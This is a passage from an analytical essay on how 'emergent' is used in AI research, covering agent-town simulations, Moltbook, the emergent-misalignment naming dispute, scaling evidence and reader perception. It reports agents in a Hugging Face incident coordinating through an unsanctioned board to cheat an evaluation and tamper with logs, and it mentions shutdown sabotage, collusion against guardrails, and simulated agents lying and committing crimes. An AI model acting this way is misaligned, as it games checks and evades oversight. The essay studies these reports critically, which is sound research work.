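Some counts disagree even where they are supposed to measure the same thing. For the mixed town, the post reports 352 crimes, while Akkil and colleagues count 237 in their breakdown by agent. That breakdown attributes 28 fires to an agent called Flora, but elsewhere the paper attributes 56 to her. The peaceful Claude town also looks less well behaved when lies are counted. Its agents told 18 verified lies, mostly when begging for credits while the records showed that they still had some.

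Fortune (2026) reported that the company ran five simulations. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times and reported one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was consistent, but they don't give the number of runs or the range of the counts. A reader therefore can't tell whether 183 crimes is typical of a Grok town or whether another run had 50.

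The study supports the claim that these models behaved very differently under the same rules. It provides much weaker evidence that interaction caused the behaviour, because it included no runs with a single agent or with communication blocked. Ten Grok agents might commit many crimes because they provoke one another, or because each would do so regardless of which agents were around it.

The prompts may also have encouraged the violence. They listed punching as one way for an agent to restore its "influence", a need it had to maintain, though they also warned that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontation was one suggested method. The first recorded fight in the Grok town involved the conflict mediator, who shouted about complacency. His instructions called complacency the enemy.

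The mixed town comes closest to a test of interaction because it places the same models among different agents. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a high-violation majority. The two Grok figures also cover different roles. The first includes all ten, and the second only three, none of them the conflict mediator. Rates also varied widely between agents with the same model. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%. A fair comparison would keep the roles the same and run both towns many times.

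The company's post gives most attention to the Claude agents, which it says adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper records three such acts, all by one agent, Kade, against Flora, who had burned down his home twice. Kade committed these three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed town's rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, with about a 26% chance of seeing none even if the other agents had no effect on him. Kade does seem to have been responding to Flora, but retaliation against an arsonist is weak evidence that he had absorbed his neighbours' norms.

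Akkil and colleagues say their observations are illustrations, not causal claims about the models. Emergence AI includes a similar caution, yet concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that future agents need formally verified safety architectures. The company sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in how customers think about agent safety. It has also published its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check these details.

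In September 2026, the company followed this with eight simulations of cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026) reported in the Semafor news article *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents can easily team up to escape restrictions. Saying that agents "team up" is a claim about interaction, so checking it requires a comparison with single agents facing the same restrictions. Eight simulations are also few if they have to cover several models and include repeats.

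### Moltbook

For groups outside the laboratory, an even more basic question is whether the members are agents at all. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026 for posts that seemed to show machines developing a society and even consciousness. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with an API key, a password for software, could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. An earlier analysis of the site's first three days had concluded that nobody could reliably tell human writing there from AI writing.

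A striking post on Moltbook is not evidence of interaction between agents until someone has established who wrote it and, if an agent did, what instructions it had. Agents may still have written some of the posts.

Even genuine agent posts can have different explanations. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which introduces a later dataset from the site, cites research suggesting that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour common in their training data, and that they shift their posts towards what gets upvotes. The drift could happen to an agent talking to itself, but the shift towards upvotes depends on reactions from others. Researchers could test for that shift by showing some agents the real votes on their posts and others random votes.

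### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents as having "coordinated" the attack through an unsanctioned message board. This description is more informative than "emergent" because readers learn what the agents did and how they communicated.

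Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them, used the message board. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This account describes what the agents were trying to achieve, but doesn't explain why they were willing to go so far.

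METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether different copies of a model colluded. These questions concern separate claims about training, abruptness, surprise and interaction.

The messages are strong evidence that the agents worked together, but they don't show how much a lone agent would have done. A lone agent might have found the same way to cheat, but the days of joint work might have depended on the message board. To find out, researchers could repeat the evaluation in a secure copy of the environment, with the board available in some runs and blocked in others, and compare how often the agents cheat and how far they go.

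## Choosing the name: the dispute over "emergent misalignment"

Writers can often do without the word "emergent", as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack shows, but this is harder when the word is part of an established name. Researchers who find that training on insecure code makes a model hostile on other topics call this emergent misalignment, even if they doubt that anything emerged. One referee who reviewed the work for *Nature* wanted a different name.

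The name first appeared in February 2025, in the preprint *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted its abstract, which introduces the name right after a sentence about a narrow task causing broad misalignment. There, "emergent" seems to mean only that the harm spread beyond the topic of the training data. Domingues and colleagues use the word similarly when they separate "genuine emergence" from misbehaviour on the training topic. This meaning matches none of the five usual claims, and it would cover anything a model learns on one topic and applies to another.

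### The exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the reviews and replies in a file headed *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the first round, the referee called the name "overclaiming" and a possible misuse of terminology, because people who study complex systems use "emergence" very differently. The referee suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" and said that calling the effect "emergence" would require evidence that it isn't limited to code.

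The authors replied that several later papers already used the name, so changing it would be impractical, and that "emergent" has a different meaning in AI research. They answered the separate objection about code by pointing out that they had already found the effect after training on number sequences with sinister associations, and that other teams had since found it with bad medical, legal and financial advice. These findings did not address the objection about what "emergent" means.

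The referee was not persuaded, and replied that use by later papers that had not been peer reviewed was no reason to keep a bad name. *Nature*, as an interdisciplinary journal, should not become "complicit in this confusion", the referee wrote. The referee cited Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell on the misuse of complex-systems terms, and argued that the effect was not emergent even in the looser sense common in language model research. The referee suggested that the authors could change the name, explain why in public and invite others to follow. The referee also set four conditions for changing an unfavourable verdict on the paper, including a clear effort to prevent the misuse of such terms.

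Another referee recommended acceptance and did not object to the word, but asked what would fall outside the category. The referee worried that almost any bad goal a model carries into a new setting might count as emergent misalignment, as might most attacks that use fine-tuning to make a model unsafe. The authors pointed in reply to their jailbreak control, which copied one of those attacks and produced a model that behaved very differently.

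In their second reply on the name, the authors apologised for not having argued the point sufficiently before. They now cited the definition by Wei and colleagues, arguing that it was so well established, with 4,000 citations, that its popular meaning was extremely unlikely to change. They pointed out that *Nature Human Behaviour*, a sister journal, had published "Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models". They also told readers in the introduction that the word has a different meaning when applied to language models, and wrote a supplementary note defending the name. The file contains no further response from the referee.

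The published title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describes the result without the word "emergent", but the abstract and the press summary from Nature Asia keep the name "emergent misalignment". The file gives no reason for the new title, so it is unclear whether the referee prompted it.

### What complex-systems researchers require

The paper the referee cited, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, concerns the abilities of language models in general. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell begin with the fact that scientists can often describe a huge system with a few variables. An engineer who knows quantities such as pressure and total mass can predict how water flows through a pipe, and knowing the position of every molecule would not usefully improve the prediction. Replacing many details with a few variables that still predict what happens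 is called coarse-graining, and the researchers consider it the minimum for emergence.

Surprise is therefore not enough for them, and neither is a sudden improvement. They mention a program that works only once it is complete, for instance after a programmer adds the final loop. Its performance jumps at that moment, but nothing has emerged. Nor does emergence have to be abrupt. For a language model, they want a small set of internal variables that explain and predict the behaviour without reference to individual parameters. They list five signs to look for, of which at least some should be present:

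- a new internal organisation that arises as the system grows and allows a simpler description
- a rapid change to a new organisation, as in a phase transition
- compressed internal representations that the model uses to work better
- new basic units with which it encodes regularities
- abilities learned on one task that solve others

They are especially cautious about calling a language model's behaviour emergent because the model is trained. Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage because of how its atoms interact, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do that. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so its complicated behaviour may just reflect complicated data. Tests of the model's answers cannot settle whether it does, so someone has to examine the model's internal workings. One of their more promising examples is OthelloGPT,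 a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They still hesitate to call this emergence, because another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

They also distinguish emergent capability, which is competence at particular tasks, from emergent intelligence, which is the ability to solve a wide range of problems with a few general ideas. Physicists do this when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. They conclude that language models have at best emergent capabilities.

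Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human thinking would fail this test of intelligence. In one experiment he cites, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same approach works, using weak rays from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. This is a reasonable objection to the standard for intelligence, but it does not apply to the standard for capabilities, which is the relevant one here because nobody takes a recommendation to hire a hitman as a sign of general intelligence.

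It is unresolved whether emergent misalignment meets the standard for calling capabilities emergent. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that is active across unrelated prompts, and adjusting it changes how often the model gives harmful answers. That makes it roughly the kind of variable that Krakauer and his co-authors ask for. If one such variable worked regardless of the training data, the referee's objection would be much weaker.

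Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on bad financial advice share an internal direction for misalignment, but Li and colleagues found that this direction does not carry over to insecure code. A single variable may therefore summarise the effect of bad advice without covering insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

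The referee was right to ask those who call the effect emergent for evidence. But the existing evidence does not justify stating flatly that the effect is not emergent.

### Whether a field can choose its own meaning

Words often have accepted special meanings in particular fields. In physics, for example, someone who stands still holding a heavy box does no work on it. McKenzie, a physicist, accepts the AI usage of "emergent" and credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison between language models and phase transitions "concrete and rigorous".

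The charge of misuse also depends on complex-systems research having one correct meaning of "emergence", and Krakauer and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no single accepted definition. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, complains that people across the sciences often use the term imprecisely and that it has become a buzzword, so imprecise use is not limited to AI research.

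The comparison with physics is weak in one respect, however, because "work" has one definition in physics and "emergent" has several in AI. Krakauer and his co-authors list the authors' own precedent, the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, among studies that call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. That is the no-training claim, whereas the definition by Wei and colleagues is about model size. Citing both shows that the word is common in AI research but doesn't show that it has a settled meaning.

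The choice of name also depends on the audience. Readers of a machine-learning conference paper can be expected to know how the field uses "emergent", but *Nature* also has readers in biology and physics, who will bring their own fields' meanings. The warning added to the introduction helps those who read that far.

### The defence in the supplementary note

In the supplementary note, Betley and colleagues argue that their finding fits how "emergent" is used in machine learning. They describe emergent abilities as ones that arise in sufficiently large models, or with enough training data, without anyone explicitly training for them, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. These abilities need not be welcome. Earlier researchers, for example, had described racial biases as emerging in large models.

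Their main evidence is that the effect is stronger in larger and more capable models. Training on insecure code produced more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, very little in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. Two other studies found more misalignment in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion. They also argue that, on the best current explanation, the model infers a malicious intention behind the training examples and applies it elsewhere, which would be extremely surprising in a weak model because it takes advanced reasoning. Finally, they know of nobody who predicted the result.

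The note therefore combines a scale claim, a no-training claim and a surprise claim. It makes no claim about interaction between parts, which is the basis of the complex-systems idea, so it could not have satisfied the referee on that point. It can still be judged by the definition the authors chose.

That definition requires the behaviour to be absent in smaller models. Betley and colleagues show that it is weaker in them, but concede that it is hard to prove weak models incapable of it. On a multiple-choice test, "absent" means a score close to guessing. For misalignment, the baseline is the model before fine-tuning. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the eight main questions, so even a 3% rate means that the behaviour is present, provided that enough answers were tested.

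Their replies to the referees raise a bigger problem. When the referee complained that the effect was tiny in every model except GPT-4o, the authors cited work by Turner and colleagues on models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and wrote that all the models tested had shown emergent misalignment. In the note, they cite the same work as evidence that the effect grows with size. Both statements can be true, but it is hard to call a behaviour absent from small models when it appears in one with 0.5 billion parameters, 350 times smaller than GPT-3.

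The same result is also a problem for the argument from mechanism. Either such a small model can infer a malicious intention, and the reasoning isn't very advanced, or it can't, and the effect doesn't depend on that reasoning. But bad medical advice may make the intention easier to infer than insecure code does, so the argument could still hold for code.

The definition by Wei and colleagues is about abilities, and it is also doubtful whether the finding is one. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors contrast their work with research on removing skills and knowledge from models, saying that they study a model's "propensity", or what it tends to do, but in the note they call the same behaviour a novel capability. Even a weak model can produce a sentence about AI enslaving humans if a user dictates it. Fine-tuning changes how often the model writes such things unprompted.

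### A narrower claim about size

One could defend a more limited version, that insecure code causes broad misalignment in large models but not in small ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then repeated both runs with a different seed. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version.

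| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

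Only two of the open models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. This evidence supports the authors' defence better than anything in their own note, because it covers four families of open models and includes a control for the harm that any fine-tuning can do.

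The threshold at 200 billion parameters is much less certain. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a larger effect with its second seed than Qwen3-235B had with either. Two seeds are also too few to sort models reliably. A model that shows the effect in half of all training runs has a one in four chance of showing it both times, and the same chance of showing it neither time.

Schreiber and Goldstein report one earlier result that points the other way. Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found less misalignment in the larger ones, though the trend was not statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein consider the low rates in all these models compatible with a threshold above 200 billion parameters.

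Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. They take this as a sign that the training erodes something the model already had rather than causing something new to emerge, though they accept that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

The name therefore roughly fits Wei and colleagues' definition for insecure code, but fits it poorly for bad advice. Small models trained on bad advice already show the effect, and in most of the families that Turner and colleagues tested, the rate rises with size. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have expected more misalignment in the large ones, and under the definition an emergent effect can't be predicted that way.

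### Keep, qualify or replace

The best argument for keeping the name "emergent misalignment" is that it is already established, and changing it now would cause confusion even if it is inaccurate. Critics of the usual account use the name too. Li and colleagues put it in the title of a paper arguing that the effect is expected generalisation. A reader who searched only for "narrow-to-wide misalignment" would miss that paper, along with the failed replications and most of the proposed remedies.

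Under this argument, whoever names a finding first gets to keep the name, however bad it is. When the referee first objected, only "several" later papers used the term. By the authors' second reply, their paper had 72 citations. The referee's proposal to change the name and publicly explain why would have been easiest to carry out at the beginning, and it becomes less realistic with every paper that uses the term.

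"Narrow-to-wide misalignment" is more precise because it describes what happens in the experiments, where models trained on one topic show harmful behaviour on many. The name fits whether or not small models show the effect, and whether or not anyone predicted it. It also doesn't imply a cause, whereas a name based on personas or overtraining would commit everyone who used it to a disputed explanation.

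The replacement is also unclear. The referee who proposed it also complained that "misalignment" is poorly defined, and "wide" or "broadly" can be as vague as "emergent". For example, a model trained on bad medical advice might tell people to commit fraud when they ask how to make money. This is broad misalignment if breadth is measured by topic, because medicine and money are different subjects, but narrow if it is measured by the kind of task, because the model learned to give bad advice and is still giving it. Going from insecure code to harmful conversation is broad in both senses, but this version of the effect is weak or missing in most open models.

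Any single name may also suggest a more stable phenomenon than researchers have found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length in the datasets. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A reader couldn't tell from either "emergent" or "narrow-to-wide" that a detail like response length can change the result.

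Anyone writing about the finding now would do best to qualify the name, using "emergent misalignment" so that people can find the work and explaining in the same sentence that it means harmful behaviour on many topics after fine-tuning on one. The *Nature* paper does much the same, with a descriptive title and the established name in its abstract. The explanation makes the sentence longer, and others may quote the name without it, especially as many papers shorten the name to "EM". A writer who also wants to claim that the effect depends on model size should do so separately, for a particular dataset and set of models.

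None of the arguments for keeping an established name apply to a behaviour that nobody has named yet. Its discoverers should choose a descriptive name before the first preprint, because by the time a referee objects to a name, other papers may already be using it.

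## How the label leads readers to dismiss, condemn or inflate a finding

A descriptive name helps only with findings that nobody has named yet. "Emergent" is already in the titles of well-known papers, and people draw conclusions from it that the evidence doesn't support. Some decide an emergent ability is an illusion, while others assume something is wrong with the model, or that it developed the behaviour by itself.

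### Dismissing a finding as a mirage

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo questioned emergent abilities in 2023, they meant sharp and unpredictable changes on specific tasks. They concluded that scoring had produced some of the reported cases, but allowed that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Their title was a question, but Stanford HAI covered the preprint under a headline that called the abilities a mirage. The line below the headline adds that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". This is a claim about how a model's parts interact, which nobody can test by re-scoring answers to arithmetic problems.

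The exaggeration came from Schaeffer as well as the journalist. He told HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Koyejo, the senior author, said more cautiously that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with the models. According to the same article, nobody disputes that large models can do things small ones can't.

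HAI reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth in ability. In the published paper, at most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. "Growth" is the wrong word for either count, because the researchers' emergence score detects jumps, and a task on which no model improved would also count as showing no emergence.

The experiments don't support the article's conclusion that we needn't worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The researchers explained jumps they had already seen, and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected in Quanta Magazine that they hadn't shown how to predict which metric will jump, or when. A finer score also doesn't help with a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers less than two years after the article.

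Later papers differ widely in how strongly they state the critique. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) cites it as challenging the claim that models showed any emergent capabilities "whatsoever". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) keeps the caveat that some jumps could be real, and treats the critique as a reason to look for them with continuous measures. It reports abrupt changes in several such measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that only the suddenness is in dispute, but a caption in the same paper says that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a smooth metric.

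That verb comes from captions in the original paper, and Berti and colleagues reject it. Only the step in the curve disappears under the new metric, but a reader who sees just the caption could easily think the models had lost the ability to add.

### Dismissing a finding because someone has explained it

The word can also lead readers to discard a result once somebody finds its cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the conclusion of Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities are "not truly emergent" because they result from in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. In this usage, an ability is truly emergent only if it has no such explanation, so it stops counting as emergent once someone explains it. Anderson used the word differently, since one of his main examples was superconductivity, which physicists had already explained.

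Lu and colleagues reasonably challenge the claim that scale alone gave the models new reasoning abilities. But the models can still do the tasks when a user includes worked examples in the prompt.

A missing explanation doesn't count against a result either. McKenzie quotes Wei and colleagues' admission that there were "few compelling explanations" for why the abilities emerge as they do. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the cause, but it doesn't show whether the researchers marked the answers correctly.

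### Condemning a behaviour before showing what is wrong

"Misalignment" means that a model has departed from what its developers intended. Many readers will also assume that the model does harm in practice and does so deliberately. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

In a June 2026 position paper, Gupta and colleagues called for stronger evidence in research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. In one experiment, they repeated work by Woodruff and by Bostock, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but unusual material. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes in art and design, and the other had scatological themes. A judge model classed 5.88% of coherent answers as emergent misalignment after training on the first dataset, and 4.52% after training on the second.

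Nothing in those datasets taught the model to harm anyone. Unusual training text may have weakened its earlier safety training, in which case the harmful answers are real but don't suggest that the model has acquired a malicious character. A reader who sees only "emergent misalignment, 5.88%" can't tell whether the model has acquired such a character or its safety training has weakened.

In another experiment, the team scored the same set of answers repeatedly, changing the version of the judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so someone comparing two studies could mistake a stricter judge for a worse model. For the same reason, the rates from the harmless datasets are a useful baseline only for results from the same judge and model.

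These experiments cast much more doubt on low rates than on high ones. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o had a rate of about 20% on the eight main questions, well above anything in either experiment. But on the preregistered questions, a referee for *Nature* noted rates of around 3% or less for every model then tested except GPT-4o. Those rates are lower than the Llama model's after training on harmless data, and smaller than the nine-point difference that came from changing the judge and threshold rule.

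Words such as "deception" cause similar problems. Researchers have trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect deception. Gupta and colleagues tried two of these on prompts where the model openly said something false, for example because the user had asked for sarcasm or only wrong answers. The probes often classed these responses as deception. An engineer who relied on the probe's name would investigate a model for lying when it had followed instructions.

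The paper proposes that researchers state which of three kinds of evidence they have.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The behaviour occurs at a certain rate, in a stated setting and under a stated method of scoring. | Monitoring, further research and disclosure to users |
| Functional | In realistic use, the behaviour reliably causes an effect that matters for safety. | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
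| Causal | A particular cause, such as a reward or an internal mechanism, produces the behaviour. | Safety arguments that have to hold in new conditions |

According to the paper, readers often take human-like terms as causal claims when the study has only behavioural evidence. In the shutdown experiments, for example, the evidence showed sabotage, but calling it "self-preservation" also implied a motive.

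Behavioural evidence alone can sometimes justify a fault word. If a developer's published rules forbid a model to suggest murder, a single answer recommending a hitman breaks them. Readers can call that answer misaligned without knowing why the model gave it or whether the user acted on it. Problems arise when a study doesn't say which rule the model broke, or when readers treat the breach as proof of intent.

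### The objection that caution costs time

One objection to demanding more evidence is that delay can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence held up regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They reply that weak evidence can justify action but should not be described as settled. A regulator could therefore require incident reports because of a behavioural study, even if the study does not address intent.

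They also concede that intuitive wording is useful. Highly technical language can hide an urgent risk, and a word like "deception" helps researchers decide what to look for. They would keep such terms as long as each study defines them. Deception could mean, for example, that a model produces false statements that increase its reward even though it has access to the correct information.

This compromise works better for a paper's readers than for the public, because headlines leave out the definition in the methods section, as the coverage of the scoring critique showed.

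### Four names for similar evidence

Researchers also make judgements when they choose the word that follows "emergent". In a 2025 paper, Lindsey wrote of "emergent introspective awareness". In December 2025, Betley and colleagues, who had coined "emergent misalignment", called a related kind of finding "weird generalization".

| Name | What the researchers report | What the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
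| Emergent abilities | Larger models do well on tasks where smaller ones only guess. | The model has gained a skill. |
| Emergent misalignment | After fine-tuning on one topic, models give harmful answers on many. | The model has a fault. |
| Emergent introspective awareness | Models give accounts of their own internal states. | The model has a mental capacity. |
| Weird generalization | Models carry what they learned from narrow data into unrelated settings. | The result is strange. |

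In each case, an important part of the evidence is models' answers, which somebody had to score. Yet readers tend to react very differently to the names, and the choice between them isn't always obvious. Betley and colleagues themselves described the misalignment as a novel capability in their note for *Nature*. They could have called it an emergent ability to infer bad intentions, and many readers would have seen it as progress.

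"Awareness" needs the most care because it has several meanings, including knowing about oneself, other people and one's situation. Gupta and colleagues cite a review concluding that several studies of AI awareness had measured only proxies for it. The criticism is of studies other than Lindsey's, but it gives readers a reason to ask which kind of awareness a test measured. A model may correctly describe one of its internal states in an experiment without being aware of anything in the everyday sense.

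"Weird generalization" is the least loaded of the four labels. It describes training in one area changing behaviour in another, and it fits harmless results as well as harmful ones. But "weird" still implies that the result is surprising, and researchers who argue that such effects are expected would reject that.

### Giving the model the credit or the blame

TDWI's *Emergent Behavior in AI*, an article for people who work with data, is subtitled "When Models Do Things Nobody Taught Them". It says that nobody programmed the abilities in or explicitly trained for them, and adds, "They emerged." One of its examples is following complex instructions, but developers have deliberately trained models to follow instructions, so the example contradicts the subtitle.

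TDWI is more careful later in the article, where it explains that all-or-nothing scoring may account for part of the effect and advises companies to test models on their own tasks. The article's main error is to treat "not an explicit goal of training" as if it meant "not learned from training", the same mistake *60 Minutes* had made about PaLM and Bengali.

Grammar may encourage this error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" usually takes a person as its subject, so it can suggest that ChatGPT intends to communicate something. The paper claims only that grammar may strengthen the impression of a mind in the program, not that grammar alone creates it.

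The word "emerged" lets a writer describe a behaviour without mentioning the people who chose the data and the rewards. "The habit of mentioning goblins emerged" is true, so readers can easily miss that it leaves out OpenAI, which rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins and could have prevented the habit.

### Experiments on how wording affects readers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions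 they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Some questions described a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the other.

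The results for language models alone are less clear. Seven measures, including the developer's responsibility, favoured no effect. Five were inconclusive, including the responsibility of the AI itself. The remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence that human-like language doesn't shift blame onto a chatbot.

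A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first change was so large that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't. The second is harder to interpret, because the questions about testing changed after the reading and there was no comparison group. Still, the experiment could clearly detect a change of opinion, and the articles' content seems to have mattered more than their style.

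In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products each. One product in each pair was described in human-like terms and the other in plain ones. Some people chose the product they would trust more for themselves, some chose the one likely to work better for its users, and some answered both questions. Overall, the human-like descriptions made no difference to people's choices.

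There was one exception in the first of the two studies. When descriptions used words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", people chose the human-like version for their own use about 57% of the time. Inie and colleagues used such words there only for recommendation systems and personal assistants, so the products may have contributed to the result. The researchers saw many good arguments against human-like descriptions of AI, which makes their overall finding of no effect more convincing.

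Neither experiment tested the word "emergent", and nobody seems to have published one that does. The study of AI perceptions doesn't test it either, because both versions of its text about language models said that the models challenge established theories and that nobody fully understands them. Much of what "emergent" conveys is that sense of mystery, which the experiment didn't vary. To test the word, researchers could give two groups the same account of an ability, calling it "emergent" for one group and "absent from the smaller models" for the other. They could then ask both groups whether the ability appeared suddenly, whether anyone had trained the model to have it, and who would be responsible if it caused harm.

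Until someone runs such a test, we know from the headlines and retellings that writers make these mistakes, but not that the word causes them. Schaeffer might have overstated his result to HAI even if everyone had called the abilities "sudden". We also can't infer much from one evening's reading about the effect of seeing a word for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for human-like language.

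### Reports that fit neither camp

Attempts to correct inflated claims can go too far. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) argues that research on AI has split into two camps. One assumes that AI systems may have minds and looks for supporting evidence, while the other assumes they don't and tries to rule that out. Someone who reports a behaviour that fits neither view risks being assigned to one camp and dismissed by the other. The paper argues that this makes it harder for people to describe what they saw without first deciding what it means.

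Bye and Kuhlmann's paper is mainly about people who have long, personal conversations with chatbots. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, many users objected, and Bye and Kuhlmann argue that commentators treated the objections as symptoms of dependency instead of asking what the users had lost. They take no position on whether AI has a mind, but argue that wrongly dismissing a person's account does harm, as does wrongly crediting a machine with feelings.

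They argue the point about the two camps but don't measure it, and they cite one paper as an example of each camp. The dispute over scoring is a partial counterexample, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* and several other papers take a middle position on it and were published without taking a side. A middle position may be easier to hold on test scores than on consciousness, and easier for researchers than for the public. The risk is a good reason to judge an odd report by its transcripts and settings before asking what its author believes about machine minds.

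This is compatible with demanding stronger evidence. A user who provides the full conversation and says how often the behaviour recurred has behavioural evidence, even if their explanation is wrong.

### What the label is good for

Supporters of the label "emergent" can point out that it alerts readers to something nobody yet understands. Wei and colleagues used it while admitting how little they could explain, and a name that implied more understanding would have hidden that. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that not all the jumps were a mirage, and that he hoped the debate would encourage a science of predicting what the next models will do. People are more likely to work on such a science if papers point out what researchers failed to predict.

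The word also connects scattered results. Wei's list of 137 abilities covers tasks that otherwise have little in common, and Berti and colleagues built a survey around the term. Readers who want to know whether a finding has held up can search for one word and find the original claim, the objections and the replies. Naming each ability after its task would make those connections much harder to find.

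The first of these benefits is temporary. An ability can keep the label long after researchers have found its cause, so a reader can infer only that somebody once found the result puzzling. The label stays useful for longer as a search term, though a search also returns papers about agents that agree on a letter and models that recommend crimes.

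## Writing the finding so that the label can be checked

Writers can save readers from guessing what "emergent" means by giving the evidence first and the label last. Journalists and other researchers often repeat only the first sentence of a finding, so that sentence should describe what the model did. The order below suits a research paper or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. A news article can follow the same order but shorten most of the steps.

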